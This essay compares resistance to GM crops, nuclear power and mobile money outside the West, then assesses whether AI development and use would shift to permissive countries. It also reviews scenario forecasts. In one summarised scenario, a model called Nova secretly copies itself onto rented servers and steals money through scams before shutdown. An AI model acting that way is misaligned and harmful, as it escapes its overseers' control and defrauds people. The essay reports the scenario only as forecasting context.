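Genetically modified (GM) crops are a good test of whether people outside the West hold technologies back, because the West split over them. American farmers began growing GM maize and soybeans on a large scale in 1996, while the European Union approved no new GM crops between 1998 and 2004, and its farmers still grow almost none. Much of Asia and Africa followed Europe, at least for food. If people outside the West rarely held a technology back, we would expect poorer and less liberal countries to have taken up the technologies that Western publics rejected.

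### GM food in India, Zambia, Kenya and the Philippines

Many GM crops contain a gene from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt) that makes the plant produce a protein that kills certain insects. In October 2009 India's regulator cleared a Bt brinjal (aubergine) for commercial growing. The environment minister, Jairam Ramesh, then held public consultations in seven cities and imposed a moratorium on 9 February 2010, according to *India says no for now to first GM vegetable*. He told Parliament that it would last until independent studies had satisfied both the public and professionals that the crop was safe. The Centre for Science and Environment's *Moratorium on Bt brinjal* reports that several of the states that grow the most brinjal had asked him to wait. Rao, a scientist who promotes biotechnology, called the minister's reasoning biased and unscientific.

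The moratorium has now lasted almost seventeen years. A panel of ministers has been reviewing GM food crops since February 2026, focusing on field trials of mustard, but the government has not decided, according to *India a complex market for GM crops with Govt indecisive, say analysts* (2026). Indian farmers nevertheless grow Bt cotton on more than 90 percent of their cotton land, and some planted it illegally before the government approved it in 2002. Bangladesh approved the same Bt brinjal in 2013.

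Zambia refused genetically modified (GM) food during a famine in 2002. Drought threatened nearly 13 million people in southern Africa, 2.4 million of them in Zambia, and the United States offered maize that was partly GM. The head of the World Food Programme said that Zambia was the only one of six affected countries to refuse GM aid in any form, according to The Western Producer's *Zambia refuses GM aid* (2002). President Levy Mwanawasa's government rejected 50,000 tons and ordered it out of the country. The World Food Programme later brought in non-GM food, ReliefWeb reported.

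Zambia's stated reasons for refusing GM maize aid were health and the environment, but the risk of losing European customers also mattered. Mail & Guardian's *Famine-stricken Africa shies away from GM maize* (2002) reports that governments in the region also feared for their exports. The political scientist Robert Paarlberg writes that British supermarkets had warned a Zambian company that they might stop buying its organic baby corn if GM maize entered the country. Some critics of the aid thought the United States had commercial motives. In *Feeding the famine* (2004), Zerbe argues that the shipments were meant to spread GM crops and had little to do with hunger.

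Kenya's cabinet banned GM food imports and the growing of GM crops on 8 November 2012, weeks after French researchers claimed in a journal article that GM maize caused tumours in rats. The journal retracted the article a year later, but the ban remained until President William Ruto's cabinet lifted it on 3 October 2022, during a drought. Within weeks, a lawyer and a farmers' group, the Kenya Peasants League, had challenged the decision in court.

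The litigation has kept GM maize out of Kenya for most of the time since. One court upheld the government's decision in 2023, and another struck out the remaining petitions in November 2024. In *Kenya Peasants League v Attorney General & 19 others* (2025), the Court of Appeal then barred the government from taking any further steps towards imports until the court had heard an appeal. The judges reasoned that GM crops reproduce and crossbreed, so Kenya could hardly get rid of them if the appeal succeeded. They did not decide whether GM food is safe.

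By September 2026 another drought had left Kenya needing to import about two million tonnes of maize, half its annual requirement. Kenyans eat white maize, which few countries grow in quantity. South Africa is one of them, but most of its white maize is GM. Wandile Sihlobo, an agricultural economist from South Africa, which has more than three million tonnes of maize to sell, urges Kenya to lift its ban on GM imports in allAfrica's *Drought-Hit Kenya Should Lift Ban On GMO Maize Imports* (2026). *Maize tangled in policy debates on price, GMOs* (Leny, 2026) reports that Kenyan critics instead blame low yields on poor soils and on fertiliser that farmers can't afford. They also fear that foreign companies will control the country's seed.

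In the Philippines the developers were public institutions, but they still met fierce opposition. The Philippine Rice Research Institute (PhilRice) helped develop Golden Rice, which contains beta-carotene and is meant to reduce vitamin A deficiency. When PhilRice applied for field trials in 2017, Greenpeace and the farmers' network Masipag were among the groups that objected, according to the Philippine Court of Appeals. On 17 April 2024 the court revoked the permits for Golden Rice and a Bt eggplant because there was no "full scientific certainty" about their effects (Pulta, 2024, *CA issues Writ of Kalikasan vs. Golden Rice, Bt Eggplant*). Its order also froze applications for every other GM crop, but the court later removed that part, according to the Inquirer.

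PhilRice asked the Supreme Court to reverse the decision, and the country's science academy, NAST PHL, objected to it in *More National Scientists, Academicians and Top Scientists* (2024). In December 2025 the case was still pending. Meanwhile, farmers were growing GM corn on 741,000 hectares, according to Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025). In April 2026 the authorities approved another GM rice, with extra iron and zinc. Masipag wants the rice's release suspended, according to Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* (2026). The industry has turned its attention to the courts. In *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026), ISAAA, an organisation that promotes biotech crops, describes a workshop it held with an industry association. The workshop included a trip to a seed plant for members of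 the judiciary.

South American farmers were much keener on GM crops. Argentina approved GM soybeans in 1996. A Brazilian court blocked them in 1998, but farmers in the south planted seed smuggled from Argentina, and in 2003 the government allowed them to sell the harvest. Brazil now grows more GM crops than any country except the United States. Most of its soybeans become animal feed, and European buyers accept GM varieties for feed, so its exporters had less to lose than Zambia's.

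### China's long delay

China is a better comparison for AI, because its government wanted GM technology and spent heavily on it. China grew GM tobacco commercially as early as 1992 but stopped in the mid-1990s for trade reasons, according to Gale, Lin and colleagues in *Is Biotechnology in China's Future?* Farmers have grown Bt cotton since 1997. In 2016 the government promised to bring GM maize and soybeans to market by 2020, but Beveridge & Diamond's *USDA Issues Annual Agricultural Biotechnology Report for China* notes that by the end of 2017 it had still not approved any major GM food or feed crop for planting.

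China finalised its first list of GM maize and soybean varieties in December 2023, almost three decades behind the United States. By October 2024 it had approved 64 varieties of maize and 17 of soybean, according to USDA's *New Genetically Modified Corn and Soybean Variety Registration List Published* (2025). The Philippine newspaper Malaya (2025) reported that analysts expected the area of GM maize to grow four- or fivefold in 2025, which would still cover only 7 percent of China's maize land, compared with over 90 percent in leading agricultural countries.

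Public distrust was one cause. When Kai Cui and Sharon Shoemaker surveyed about 2,000 people across China in 2016, 47 percent viewed GM food negatively and 12 percent positively. UkrAgroConsult's *China will increase GM corn acreage by 4-5 times this year* (2025) mentions public scepticism, tight government controls and mixed test results. Industrial policy was another cause. President Xi Jinping did not want foreign companies to "dominate the agricultural biotechnology product market", according to eFeedLink (2016), and domestic seed companies needed time to catch up.

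The delay shows that a one-party state can hold back a technology it has paid for, and that public opinion may be part of the reason. But neither public opinion nor the need to wait for domestic companies is a reason for China to delay AI at present. Most Chinese internet users like AI, and Chinese companies already make some of the best models. China also abstained from GM crops less than the official record suggests. It was the world's largest importer of them throughout the delay, and eFeedLink mentions reports of farmers planting unapproved GM maize and rice.

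### What the refusals cost

The harm from refusing GM crops is hard to estimate. The economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman calculated in 2014 that India had lost about 1.4 million years of life over a decade because Golden Rice was delayed. That figure depends on the crop having been ready in the early 2000s, but it still yielded less than ordinary rice in field trials ten years later. In 2017 Wesseler and colleagues estimated that Kenya could have saved between 440 and 4,000 lives if it had adopted GM maize in 2006. The range is wide because nobody knows how much more food poor families would have eaten.

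Most people in these countries lost too little to notice. Vijesh Krishna and Matin Qaim projected in 2008 that Bt brinjal would be worth about $108 million a year to India, or roughly nine cents per person. A minister can refuse a gain that small with little fear of losing votes. Refusing AI would be much harder if it doubled incomes in neighbouring countries.

### Nuclear power in Taiwan, Japan and South Korea

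Asian democracies gave up something much more valuable when they turned away from nuclear power. Japan's 54 reactors produced almost 30 percent of its electricity before an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011. By May 2012 all of them were offline, and from September 2013 the country went almost two years without nuclear power. The government estimated that extra imported fuel cost 3.6 trillion yen (about $36 billion), or 0.7 percent of GDP, in 2013 alone.

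Restarting them has been slow. Operators need to pass stricter safety checks and, in practice, get the consent of the prefecture's governor, and judges have sometimes ordered reactors to stop. By early 2026 fifteen had restarted, including one at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the world's largest nuclear plant. Public opinion also changed abruptly. In a 2009 government survey about 60 percent of Japanese people favoured expanding nuclear power, but after the accident majorities opposed restarting reactors for about a decade. Few Japanese people are hostile to AI today, but the nuclear case suggests that a serious accident could quickly change that.

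Taiwan has gone further and closed all its nuclear reactors, even though it imports almost all its energy and its chip industry, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, uses a great deal of electricity. The government mothballed a nearly finished plant in 2014 after mass protests and a hunger strike by a veteran opposition politician, and the party that won power in 2016 promised to end nuclear power by 2025. The last reactor closed in May 2025. In a referendum that August, 74 percent of voters wanted to restart it if it proved safe, but the 4.3 million votes in favour fell short of the required quarter of the electorate. The economy ministry has since accepted that a restart is feasible.

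Opposition to nuclear power had less effect in South Korea. President Moon Jae-in took office in 2017 promising a gradual phase-out, and let a jury of 471 citizens decide whether to finish two reactors already under construction. After a month of study, 59.5 percent voted to finish them. His successor abandoned the phase-out in 2022, and in January 2026 Lee Jae-myung's government confirmed plans for two more large reactors. The country has 26 reactors, which generate about a third of its electricity.

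China, by contrast, is building about as many reactors as the rest of the world put together. Its government paused approvals after Fukushima and still doesn't allow nuclear power stations inland. Protesters in Jiangmen in 2013 and Lianyungang in 2016 got local officials to drop plans for nuclear fuel plants, but did not slow the national programme much. China built reactors because it needed electricity, and would have done so whatever Germany did with its own. The result looks like what people expect for AI if the West holds back, except that Western restraint did not cause it.

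### Mobile money and digital identity

Kenyans took up mobile money faster than almost anyone had expected. The phone company Safaricom launched M-Pesa in March 2007. A customer hands cash to a local agent and sends the credit by text message, and the recipient collects cash from another agent. Within about four years, roughly 70 percent of households were using it. Most of them had no bank account, and their alternative was often to send an envelope of cash with a bus driver.

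The main opponents of M-Pesa were banks, which saw it as a competitor exempt from banking rules. In December 2008 the acting finance minister ordered an audit of the service, but the central bank found it sound and let it continue. By then millions of people relied on M-Pesa, so closing it would have been very unpopular.

Digital payments also grew quickly in India. The Unified Payments Interface (UPI), which lets people transfer money between banks by phone, started in 2016 and handled about 20 billion payments a month by August 2025. Small traders in the state of Karnataka had liked UPI, but some turned against it in July 2025, when tax officials used payment records to work out traders' earnings and sent tax demands to thousands of them. Some shops in Bengaluru put up signs saying they accepted only cash.

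Digital identity met much more opposition. In 2010 India began issuing Aadhaar numbers, which are linked to fingerprints and iris scans, and by 2016 it had enrolled a billion people. A retired judge, K.S. Puttaswamy, challenged the system in court in 2012, and campaigners documented poor families who had lost food rations because of it. In 2018, when almost every adult already had a number, the Supreme Court let the government require Aadhaar for welfare and tax, but not for bank accounts or phone contracts. Kenya registered about 38 million people in a similar scheme, Huduma Namba, in 2019, but the High Court declared the rollout of its cards unlawful in 2021 and the next government replaced the scheme.

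Kenya accepted mobile money, fought over digital identity and kept out GM maize within about fifteen years. Its population was largely the same throughout, so a general Kenyan attitude to technology can hardly explain the different outcomes. M-Pesa, the mobile money service, was voluntary and useful from the first day, while the benefits of the identity scheme went largely to the state.

### Technologies that people resisted despite the incentives

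AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has looked for such refusals more systematically. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm that would not directly affect them. The group's *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws lessons from three of them: nuclear power, human challenge trials (in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine), and geoengineering (artificially cooling the planet). Its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that the geoengineering countries have forgone would be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century.

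These cases are evidence against the claim that nobody ever turns down a valuable technology. They can't show how often people do, because the project looks for refusals and leaves out the many technologies that everyone adopted. Estimates of geoengineering's value are also projections that vary by a factor of ten, and nobody has yet had to turn down a working system that was making their neighbours rich.

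The definition also excludes much of the history outside the West. Zambia's president worried about Zambian health and exports, and the Japanese feared another accident in Japan. In both cases, the harm would have fallen on the country that resisted. Resistance to AI over jobs or deepfakes is mostly of this kind. But a government that gave up powerful AI because of the danger to the whole world would be closer to the cases AI Impacts collects.

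### How well the comparison fits AI

| Technology | Available from abroad if a government refuses it | Benefits the user at once | Needs a large local site | Military value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GM crops | Often, as smuggled seed | Farmers, but hardly shoppers | No | Low |
| Nuclear reactors | Only through power lines | No | Yes | High for countries that want nuclear weapons |
| Mobile payments | Rarely, as they need local agents or banks | Yes | No | Low |
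| AI software | Usually | Yes | No | High |
| AI data centres | Yes, over the internet | Through the software they run | Yes | High |

AI software has more advantages than any of the earlier technologies did. Like M-Pesa, it helps people from the first day, and like soybean seed, it can spread before the government decides whether to allow it. A ministry can block a chatbot that runs on a company's computers, as Indonesia did with Grok, but it can't easily recall a model that people have already downloaded. The Kenyan judges' worry about seed that reproduces therefore applies better to open models than to chatbots.

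European buyers would also put less pressure on exporters to avoid AI, because a supermarket that can test maize for a foreign gene can't test whether a Zambian exporter used AI to write its invoices. European distaste for AI is therefore less likely to spread to the countries that trade with Europe.

Military value makes a major power much less likely to give up AI development, but a country can use a technology in its military without adopting it in civilian life. Israel is widely believed to have nuclear weapons but has never built a nuclear power station. A government could likewise buy AI for its drones while keeping it out of its schools and taxis.

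For transformative AI, the length of a delay matters as much as whether a refusal is permanent. China eventually approved GM maize and Japan is restarting its reactors, which fits the view of Barnett and colleagues that bans only delay a valuable technology. But those delays lasted ten to thirty years. If AI could transform an economy by the early 2030s, a country that waited even ten years would miss most of the change while it was happening. Its delay might not slow AI elsewhere, since one permissive country might be enough to develop the technology.

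Data centres resemble nuclear reactors more than chatbots do. Both are large, fixed and expensive, need permits, and give their neighbours a reason to object. But a Japanese governor can in practice veto the restart of a reactor, while the city of Hino could only ask Mitsui Fudosan to change its data centre. Computing is also easier to import than electricity. Taiwan has no power lines to other countries, so when it closed its reactors it had to generate the electricity another way at home. If it refused a data centre, its companies could rent the same computing from Malaysia.

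## How scenarios treat resistance outside the West

People who think it is futile for the United States and Europe to restrain AI expect its development and use to move to countries that permit it. How much would move depends partly on how strongly those countries resist AI. Forecasts and scenarios of advanced AI seldom consider this resistance, although some of their conclusions depend on it.

### Why restraint in one place might fail

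In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu ask whether AI could make world output grow by more than 30 percent in a year. They give about even odds to widespread automation followed by such growth this century. They say governments could slow it by restricting the largest training runs (above roughly 10^27 computing operations), banning AI from hospitals and courtrooms unless a human supervises it, or using copyright law to keep data from developers.

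Erdil and Besiroglu think such rules could delay AI but probably not for several decades. To delay it that long, the rules would have to last and cover most of the world, even as better software made them harder to enforce. In image recognition, by the estimates they cite, the computing needed for a given level of performance halves every 9 to 16 months. If it also halved every year for language models, a training run that takes 10^27 operations today would take about a thousandth as many in ten years. Inspectors would then have to watch thousands of small data centres instead of a few giant ones.

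Their historical example is England, which tried from the 1780s to the 1840s to keep its industrial machines and skilled workers at home. Smugglers got both out, and the government eventually gave up. The foreigners who received the machines wanted them, so the example shows how hard it is to withhold a technology from eager buyers. It is little evidence about countries where many people would rather not have the technology. Erdil and Besiroglu mention public apprehension as one possible cause of regulation, but don't ask whether that apprehension is stronger in some countries than in others.

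*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Tom Davidson, Forethought, 2025) starts from a different question, but its reasoning also applies here. Today, if two economies grow at the same percentage rate, one that is eight times as large as the other stays eight times as large. But if AI and robots could do all work, a country could turn its output into more workers, which would produce more output. Growth would then speed up as an economy got larger, so the larger economy would pull further ahead.

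Trade changes this, because countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy. If all countries use the same AI, a bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. A permissive bloc with a tenth of world output could do so only if the other countries held back from using AI.

Davidson finds one objection most convincing, which is that technology spreads. Countries that are behind can copy what the leader had to invent, as Japan and China did in the 20th century. He concludes that a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world only through a large, coordinated effort to stop others from copying it. If so, a country that held back for a few years might lose less than people fear, since it could copy the results later.

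His account of how AI would spread is less comforting for such a country. He expects American AI companies to compete to sell their systems' advice to foreign firms, for example by telling workers in a German factory how to build better robots with their existing machines. If Germany forbade this, the companies could go to factories in Vietnam or Mexico. Production would then move to places that accept AI, even if they never developed AI of their own.

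A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* goes further and argues that even a small nation could outgrow the rest, because once AI systems have replaced a company's human researchers, no humans are left to leak its secrets. The commenter adds that the nation would need a sizeable head start, and that the rest of the world must neither attack it nor impose a very strong embargo. Countries that had restricted AI at home out of fear would have an obvious motive to impose one.

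### How quickly output could shift

Suppose a bloc of countries that permits AI produces 10 percent of world output, and its economy grows 10 percentage points a year faster than the rest of the world's. Its output starts at one ninth of the rest of the world's. With continuously compounded growth, that ratio is multiplied by e^(0.10t) after t years, so the bloc reaches half of world output when e^(0.10t) = 9, which takes ln(9)/0.10, or about 22 years. If the growth gap is 30 points, it takes about 7 years.

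The same formula gives these times for other starting shares:

| Permissive bloc's starting share of world output | Years to reach half, growing 10 points faster | Years to reach half, growing 30 points faster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (a small country) | 53 | 18 |
| 10% | 22 | 7 |
| 17% (roughly China) | 16 | 5 |
| 33% | 7 | 2 |

Even a 10-point gap would be extraordinary. In its fastest three decades, China's economy grew by about 10 percent a year, roughly 7 points faster than the world's. The table also assumes that the other countries never lift their restrictions. If they did so after five years and growth rates then converged, the bloc that started with 10 percent of world output would have about 15 percent in the slower case and 33 percent in the faster one. The share of world output that the other countries lose from a five-year pause could therefore be small or very large, depending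 on how much growth AI produces.

A large gap in output could open without anyone banning AI outright. *Explosive growth from AI automation* includes a simple model in which people still do a fraction *f* of all tasks and AI does the rest at almost no cost. In this model, AI multiplies output by f^((1−ρ)/ρ), where ρ measures how far a shortage of one kind of work holds back the others. For ρ = −1, which is within the range Erdil and Besiroglu consider plausible, the factor is 1/f². Output therefore rises 100-fold if people still do a tenth of the tasks, but only fourfold if they do half.

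Erdil and Besiroglu use *f* for work that AI cannot do cheaply, but the arithmetic is the same for work that a society reserves for people because it wants human teachers, judges, nurses and drivers. Suppose one country reserves a tenth of its work for people, another reserves half, and both take 20 years to automate the rest. The first country grows by 23 percent a year and the second by 7 percent.

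The model's results are exaggerated because it gives both countries unlimited AI and assumes that workers move easily into the jobs that remain. Erdil and Besiroglu trust it less than their other arguments. It also counts only output, so it leaves out the benefit to a patient of getting a human nurse they strongly prefer. But it does show that displacement depends on the difference in resistance between regions, not just on how strong Western resistance is. If Indonesians also wanted half of their work done by people, Indonesia would not pull ahead of Europe.

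### Whether one permissive country is enough

Suppose ten countries could host the development of advanced AI, and each has a 90 percent chance of resisting. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten resist is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent, so there is about a 65 percent chance that at least one goes ahead, even though resistance is strong everywhere. If their decisions are perfectly correlated, so that all ten resist or none does, the chance that all ten resist is 90 percent.

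Real countries would not decide independently. A terrible accident could frighten all ten at once, and governments copy each other's laws, both of which could make it more likely that all ten resist. But competition could lower the chance below 0.35, because if nine countries refuse AI, the tenth has more reason to accept it and attract all the investment that the others turned away.

The number of countries able to take part matters just as much, and it depends on chips, capital, energy and access to other people's models. If each country independently has a 0.9 chance of resisting, the chance that all of them resist is 0.81 with two countries and about 0.005 with fifty.

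Chips are the tightest limit. The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) notes that Taiwan makes over 90 percent of the most advanced chips and that Nvidia has 92 percent of the market for the processors that run AI. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that all the world's computing hardware could run at most about 100 million simulated workers, or roughly 3 percent of the human workforce. There are far more chips now, but a country with excellent AI software and few chips would still gain little.

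The effect of Western restraint therefore depends on whether it extends to chip exports. If the United States limited AI at home but let Nvidia sell to anyone, Nvidia would look for buyers abroad, and AI development would probably move to where the chips went. If the United States also stopped exports, it would slow the countries that might otherwise have benefited. China would be slowed least because it makes some of its own chips, though it still needs foreign equipment to make the best ones.

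A lack of capital or energy rules out fewer countries. The Government Office for Science expects the largest training runs to cost over a billion dollars by 2027, which most companies can't afford but many governments could. Data centres cost much more. The Gulf states are becoming centres for AI computing because they have cheap energy and plentiful capital, and the office expects China to benefit over the longer term from its unmatched energy production.

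A country that wants only to use AI needs much less, because it can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the numbers that make it work. According to the office, such models match the best closed ones after about three months, a lag that matters to competing developers but hardly to a hospital. But in one of the office's scenarios the lag grows to around 18 months, and in another the notable developers stop publishing their models because they fear misuse and theft.

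Development could therefore move only to a few countries, of which China is by far the most important, while use could move almost anywhere.

### What the British government's scenarios assume

The Government Office for Science wrote five scenarios for 2030 so that British officials could test their policies against different futures. It scored each one for several factors, including adoption:

| Scenario | Adoption, from 1 to 5 | Public opinion |
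|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | Considerable opposition, populist parties campaign against AI |
| Open Frontier | 3 | Mixed, with some uses unwelcome in health, education and justice |
| Augmented Growth | 4 | Fairly high trust after public services improve |
| Transformation Economy | 5 | Large protests, populist campaigns, AI the decisive political issue |
| Take-Off | 4 | Strong hostility in parts of the population, mass protests |

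Populist parties campaign against AI in both Slow Burn, the scenario with the lowest adoption, and Transformation Economy, the one with the highest. In Slow Burn, opposition deters some organisations from using AI. In Transformation Economy, people protest because AI has already taken their jobs, and the protests don't slow adoption.

The office's five scenarios all assume, as an annex states, that regulation or "public backlash hasn't prevented this course of action". They also leave out any intervention by the British government, so that officials can add their own policies and see what changes. That makes sense for their purpose, but it removes the main way in which angry voters could affect AI. The office acknowledges that public trust could turn out to be one of the most important influences on adoption, particularly if it led governments to intervene. The scenarios are therefore not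 evidence that a backlash would fail.

The Government Office for Science makes no explicit assumptions about public opposition in Asia, Africa or Latin America. But in its Open Frontier scenario, Chinese AI is the default choice outside the United States and Europe, and China sets the standards in most regions. This would require people and governments across three continents to accept Chinese systems, and the office doesn't discuss whether they would. Its annex describes research on people's reluctance to rely on machines, including a study in which 90 percent of participants preferred advice they believed came from a human expert, but doesn't say whether this preference varies between countries.

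In Slow Burn, China gains on the United States because technical advances slow down, investors lose money, and companies compete on price and deployment, which suits China's strengths in energy and manufacturing. The British public is hostile to AI in the scenario, but the office doesn't give this as a reason for China's progress, so the scenario doesn't illustrate the displacement argument.

The guide to using the scenarios suggests that readers discuss how someone "in another part of the world" would see them. That is a good exercise, but readers have to supply the regional differences themselves. None of the outside experts the office thanks is from an institution in Asia, Africa or Latin America.

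### Protest and refusal in other scenarios

A European think tank pays more attention to public resistance. In Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, it presents five scenarios with two endings each and warns that many people underestimate how strongly societies may resist the changes AI brings. Protests break out in four of the five scenarios, but they achieve little against AI itself:

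- In Plateau, criminals use freely available models for a wave of cyberattacks. Protests erupt in major capitals, but nobody can recall models that are already online. Governments later ban the publication of large new ones.
- In Big AI, people whose jobs have disappeared protest while a few American companies keep growing.
- In Arms race, people in several countries demand to know what their governments are building in secret, and learn almost nothing.
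- In Take-off, terrorists use AI to make a virus, and the authorities only just contain it. After furious protests, governments crack down on biology laboratories, while companies go on integrating AI into everything they do.

Public pressure has more effect in the fifth scenario, Diplomacy. A model called Nova secretly copies itself onto rented servers and steals about $140,000, mostly through online scams, before its developer shuts it down. The American president asks companies to pause new releases, and governments hold an emergency summit. A small group of "AI-refusers" grows into a movement of millions who support businesses that guarantee human service.

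The Centre for Future Generations scenario mentions a region only when the refusers' concerns begin to influence European policy debates. Elsewhere, it says that public anxiety mobilises citizens "across countries" but doesn't name any. It doesn't describe public opposition in India, Indonesia, Nigeria or Brazil. The scenario would have ended quite differently if European refusers had faced a billion enthusiastic users in Asia, or had found allies there.

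*AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, describes something closer to worldwide opposition. Ten thousand people protest against AI in Washington in late 2026. A year later, after a leak about a dangerous American system, European leaders call for a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join them. But this international opposition comes from governments that fear American power, and the scenario includes little about what their citizens think. A small committee in the United States decides whether to slow down or carry on.

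The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* asks whether AI will separate rich and poor countries as the Industrial Revolution did. According to its introduction, it compares countries by AI investment, model performance and adoption. These measures reveal resistance only after it has reduced investment or use. Before the Fukushima accident, similar measures of nuclear power would have shown Japan as a leader, with no sign that it would soon switch off all its reactors.

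These works are also not fully independent. Davidson commented on drafts by Erdil and Besiroglu and advised the Centre for Future Generations, as did two members of the AI Futures Project. If forecasters who know each other all leave out the same thing, their agreement is weak evidence that it doesn't matter.

### Whether a Western backlash helps China

*The Economist* warned in July 2026 that a backlash against AI in the West would help China. That is right only if the backlash slows Western AI more than China's own problems slow Chinese AI, and if China has enough chips to use the opportunity. The warning is more convincing about deployment, where China has factories and cheap energy, than about developing the best models, where it has depended on foreign chip-making equipment.

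The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued in 2023 that a moral backlash could slow the development of human-level AI, and that this would be good. He thought the backlash would work through shame as well as law. If people came to see building such systems as wicked, talented graduates would choose other careers and investors would put their money elsewhere.

Stigma could influence researchers beyond the reach of a country's laws. A researcher in Bangalore may care what colleagues in London think of her, though no British regulator has power over her. But stigma could also displace AI research. If respectable companies gave up AI, researchers who felt no shame would still want jobs, and a government that admired them could hire them. Miller's mechanism works best if moral attitudes to AI are similar across countries. Where people admire AI researchers as national heroes, Western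 disapproval might even make those researchers prouder.

In 2022 Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, questioned whether the AI race is worth winning. If powerful AI is likely to destroy the winner too, a rival's decision to build it is a poor reason to hurry, though people often treat AI as a contest that any country loses by slowing down.

Some invented numbers show when this argument works. Suppose two countries can race to build powerful AI. The winner gets a benefit worth 100, the loser gets 40, and a catastrophe leaves both with nothing. If one country holds back, the other wins but can be careful, so the risk of catastrophe is 30 percent. The expected benefit to the country that holds back is therefore 0.7 × 40 = 28.

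If both race, each has an equal chance of winning, so each can expect 70 if there is no catastrophe. With a 40 percent risk of catastrophe, racing is worth 0.6 × 70 = 42, which is better than holding back. With a 60 percent risk it is worth 28, the same as holding back, and above 60 percent a country should hold back even though its rival goes ahead. So even if displacement were complete, whether restraint was a mistake would depend on how much it reduces the danger and how bad it is to come second.

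The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2025 that AI is a "normal technology", which will spread over decades because organisations, laws and habits change slowly. Both sides tend to assume that its effects will come quickly. Factories took about forty years to get the full benefit of electric motors because they had to be redesigned around them. If AI is similar, a country that spends five years writing careful rules loses little, and China has much less to gain from a Western backlash.

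AI has advanced very quickly since they wrote, but their argument is mainly about adoption, which remains low in much of Asia and Africa. The argument would fail if AI systems could reorganise firms themselves, or if new firms run mostly by AI replaced the old ones. In the Government Office for Science's Slow Burn scenario, AI spreads at about the speed of electricity in the early 20th century, while in its Transformation Economy scenario, AI spreads faster than any earlier technology.

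### Whether opposition has time to matter

Short timelines leave opponents little time to affect development. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. It also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Most opposition works slowly. The campaign in Cerrillos delayed Google's data centre by more than six years, but a company that needs computing power in 2027 can use one of its other sites. Brazil's AI bill has been before Congress for more than three years. Executive orders are faster, as when Indonesia blocked Grok within days, but blocking access to a model doesn't stop its developer from building a better one. Strikes may not slow AI development much either, since AI companies can automate their own research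 without replacing anyone in Jakarta or Nairobi.

Even in the Diplomacy scenario, where the public is alarmed and governments cooperate, the United States and China do not reach an agreement until early 2029, more than a year after the news about Nova in late 2027. The agreement stops companies from releasing more capable models to the public but lets them keep developing them internally. If AI research is automated in 2027, as the AI Futures Project forecasts, the agreement would come too late to prevent it. The project's forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, so it does not show that opposition is futile.

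Opponents have longer to affect how people use AI. Even with a growth gap of 30 percentage points, the permissive bloc that starts with 10 percent of world output needs seven years to reach half. Much of the disruption would come during those years, as workers lose jobs and find out whether their governments will help them, so resistance that was weak in 2026 could be strong by 2030.

Lost sales abroad would probably slow development only slightly. If an AI company gets 40 percent of its budget from sales, and countries that account for 30 percent of those sales stop buying, the company loses 12 percent of its budget. The computing used to train AI models has grown about fivefold a year, according to figures cited by the Government Office for Science. At that rate, a company with 12 percent less to spend would reach any given amount of computing about a month late.

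The delay would be longer if the lost sales frightened investors. If computing grew threefold a year instead of fivefold, a 25-fold increase would take nearly three years instead of two. That would seriously set back a company that expected to automate most of its research in 2027, though its competitors might be less affected.

Countries that make essential parts for AI have more influence. A long strike or power shortage in Taiwan or South Korea could slow AI everywhere, though many chip workers there, such as Samsung's, profit from AI. In Open Frontier, progress slows after 2028 because conflict disrupts these supply chains, and a long shutdown for any other reason would have a similar effect.

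China is the only country outside the West where domestic opposition could directly slow the development of the most capable models. Opponents would have to persuade the leadership, and Chinese disputes so far have been about the uses of AI, such as robotaxis, and about dismissals, rather than about developing more capable models. A frightening accident in a Chinese AI laboratory might change the leadership's mind faster than years of complaints from drivers.

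### Replacing the assumption with a range

A planner who now assumes that resistance outside the West is low could treat it as uncertain instead. When Britain's health department adapted the government's scenarios, it assumed very capable AI and varied other things, such as how deeply the health system adopted it. A planner interested in displacement could likewise keep AI's abilities fixed and vary resistance by country.

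The table below gives three illustrative levels of resistance for a single country. The third column uses the simple model of reserved work with ρ = −1.

| Resistance | Share of work reserved for people | Eventual rise in output | Signs to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 100-fold | Unions ask for bonuses, and blocks on AI products end within weeks |
| Medium | 30% | 11-fold | Ministries refuse systems that work well in order to protect jobs |
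| High | 50% | 4-fold | Refusals survive a change of government and spread to neighbouring countries |

The signs are more useful if the planner chooses them in advance. Otherwise it is easy to dismiss each new protest as an exception, or to treat each one as the start of a revolt. Good signs also have few other explanations. A cancelled data centre may mean only that the company found cheaper land, so the planner should check whether the company built it somewhere else. A strike over robots is stronger evidence if the union turns down money and insists on limits. Annual surveys of whole populations in countries such as India, Indonesia and Nigeria would help if they repeated the same question.

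Suppose the planner thinks there is a 20 percent chance that resistance in India is high. Then a large Indian state bans AI from its schools and clinics, admitting that the systems work but saying it wants to keep teachers and nurses in their jobs. If the planner thinks such a ban is four times as likely when resistance is high as when it isn't, the odds rise from 1:4 to 1:1, or a probability of 50 percent. If five years instead pass with heavy job losses and no such bans, the probability should fall well below 20 percent.

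The planner also needs to judge whether any capable country would go ahead. Suppose that only three countries could host advanced development, and that each has a 10 to 60 percent chance of restricting it. At 10 percent, at least one will almost certainly permit it. At 60 percent, the chance that at least one permits it is still 78 percent if the three decide independently, but only 40 percent if they all make the same choice. In that case, a policy that makes sense only if somebody else is sure to build the technology would depend on a claim that is probably false.

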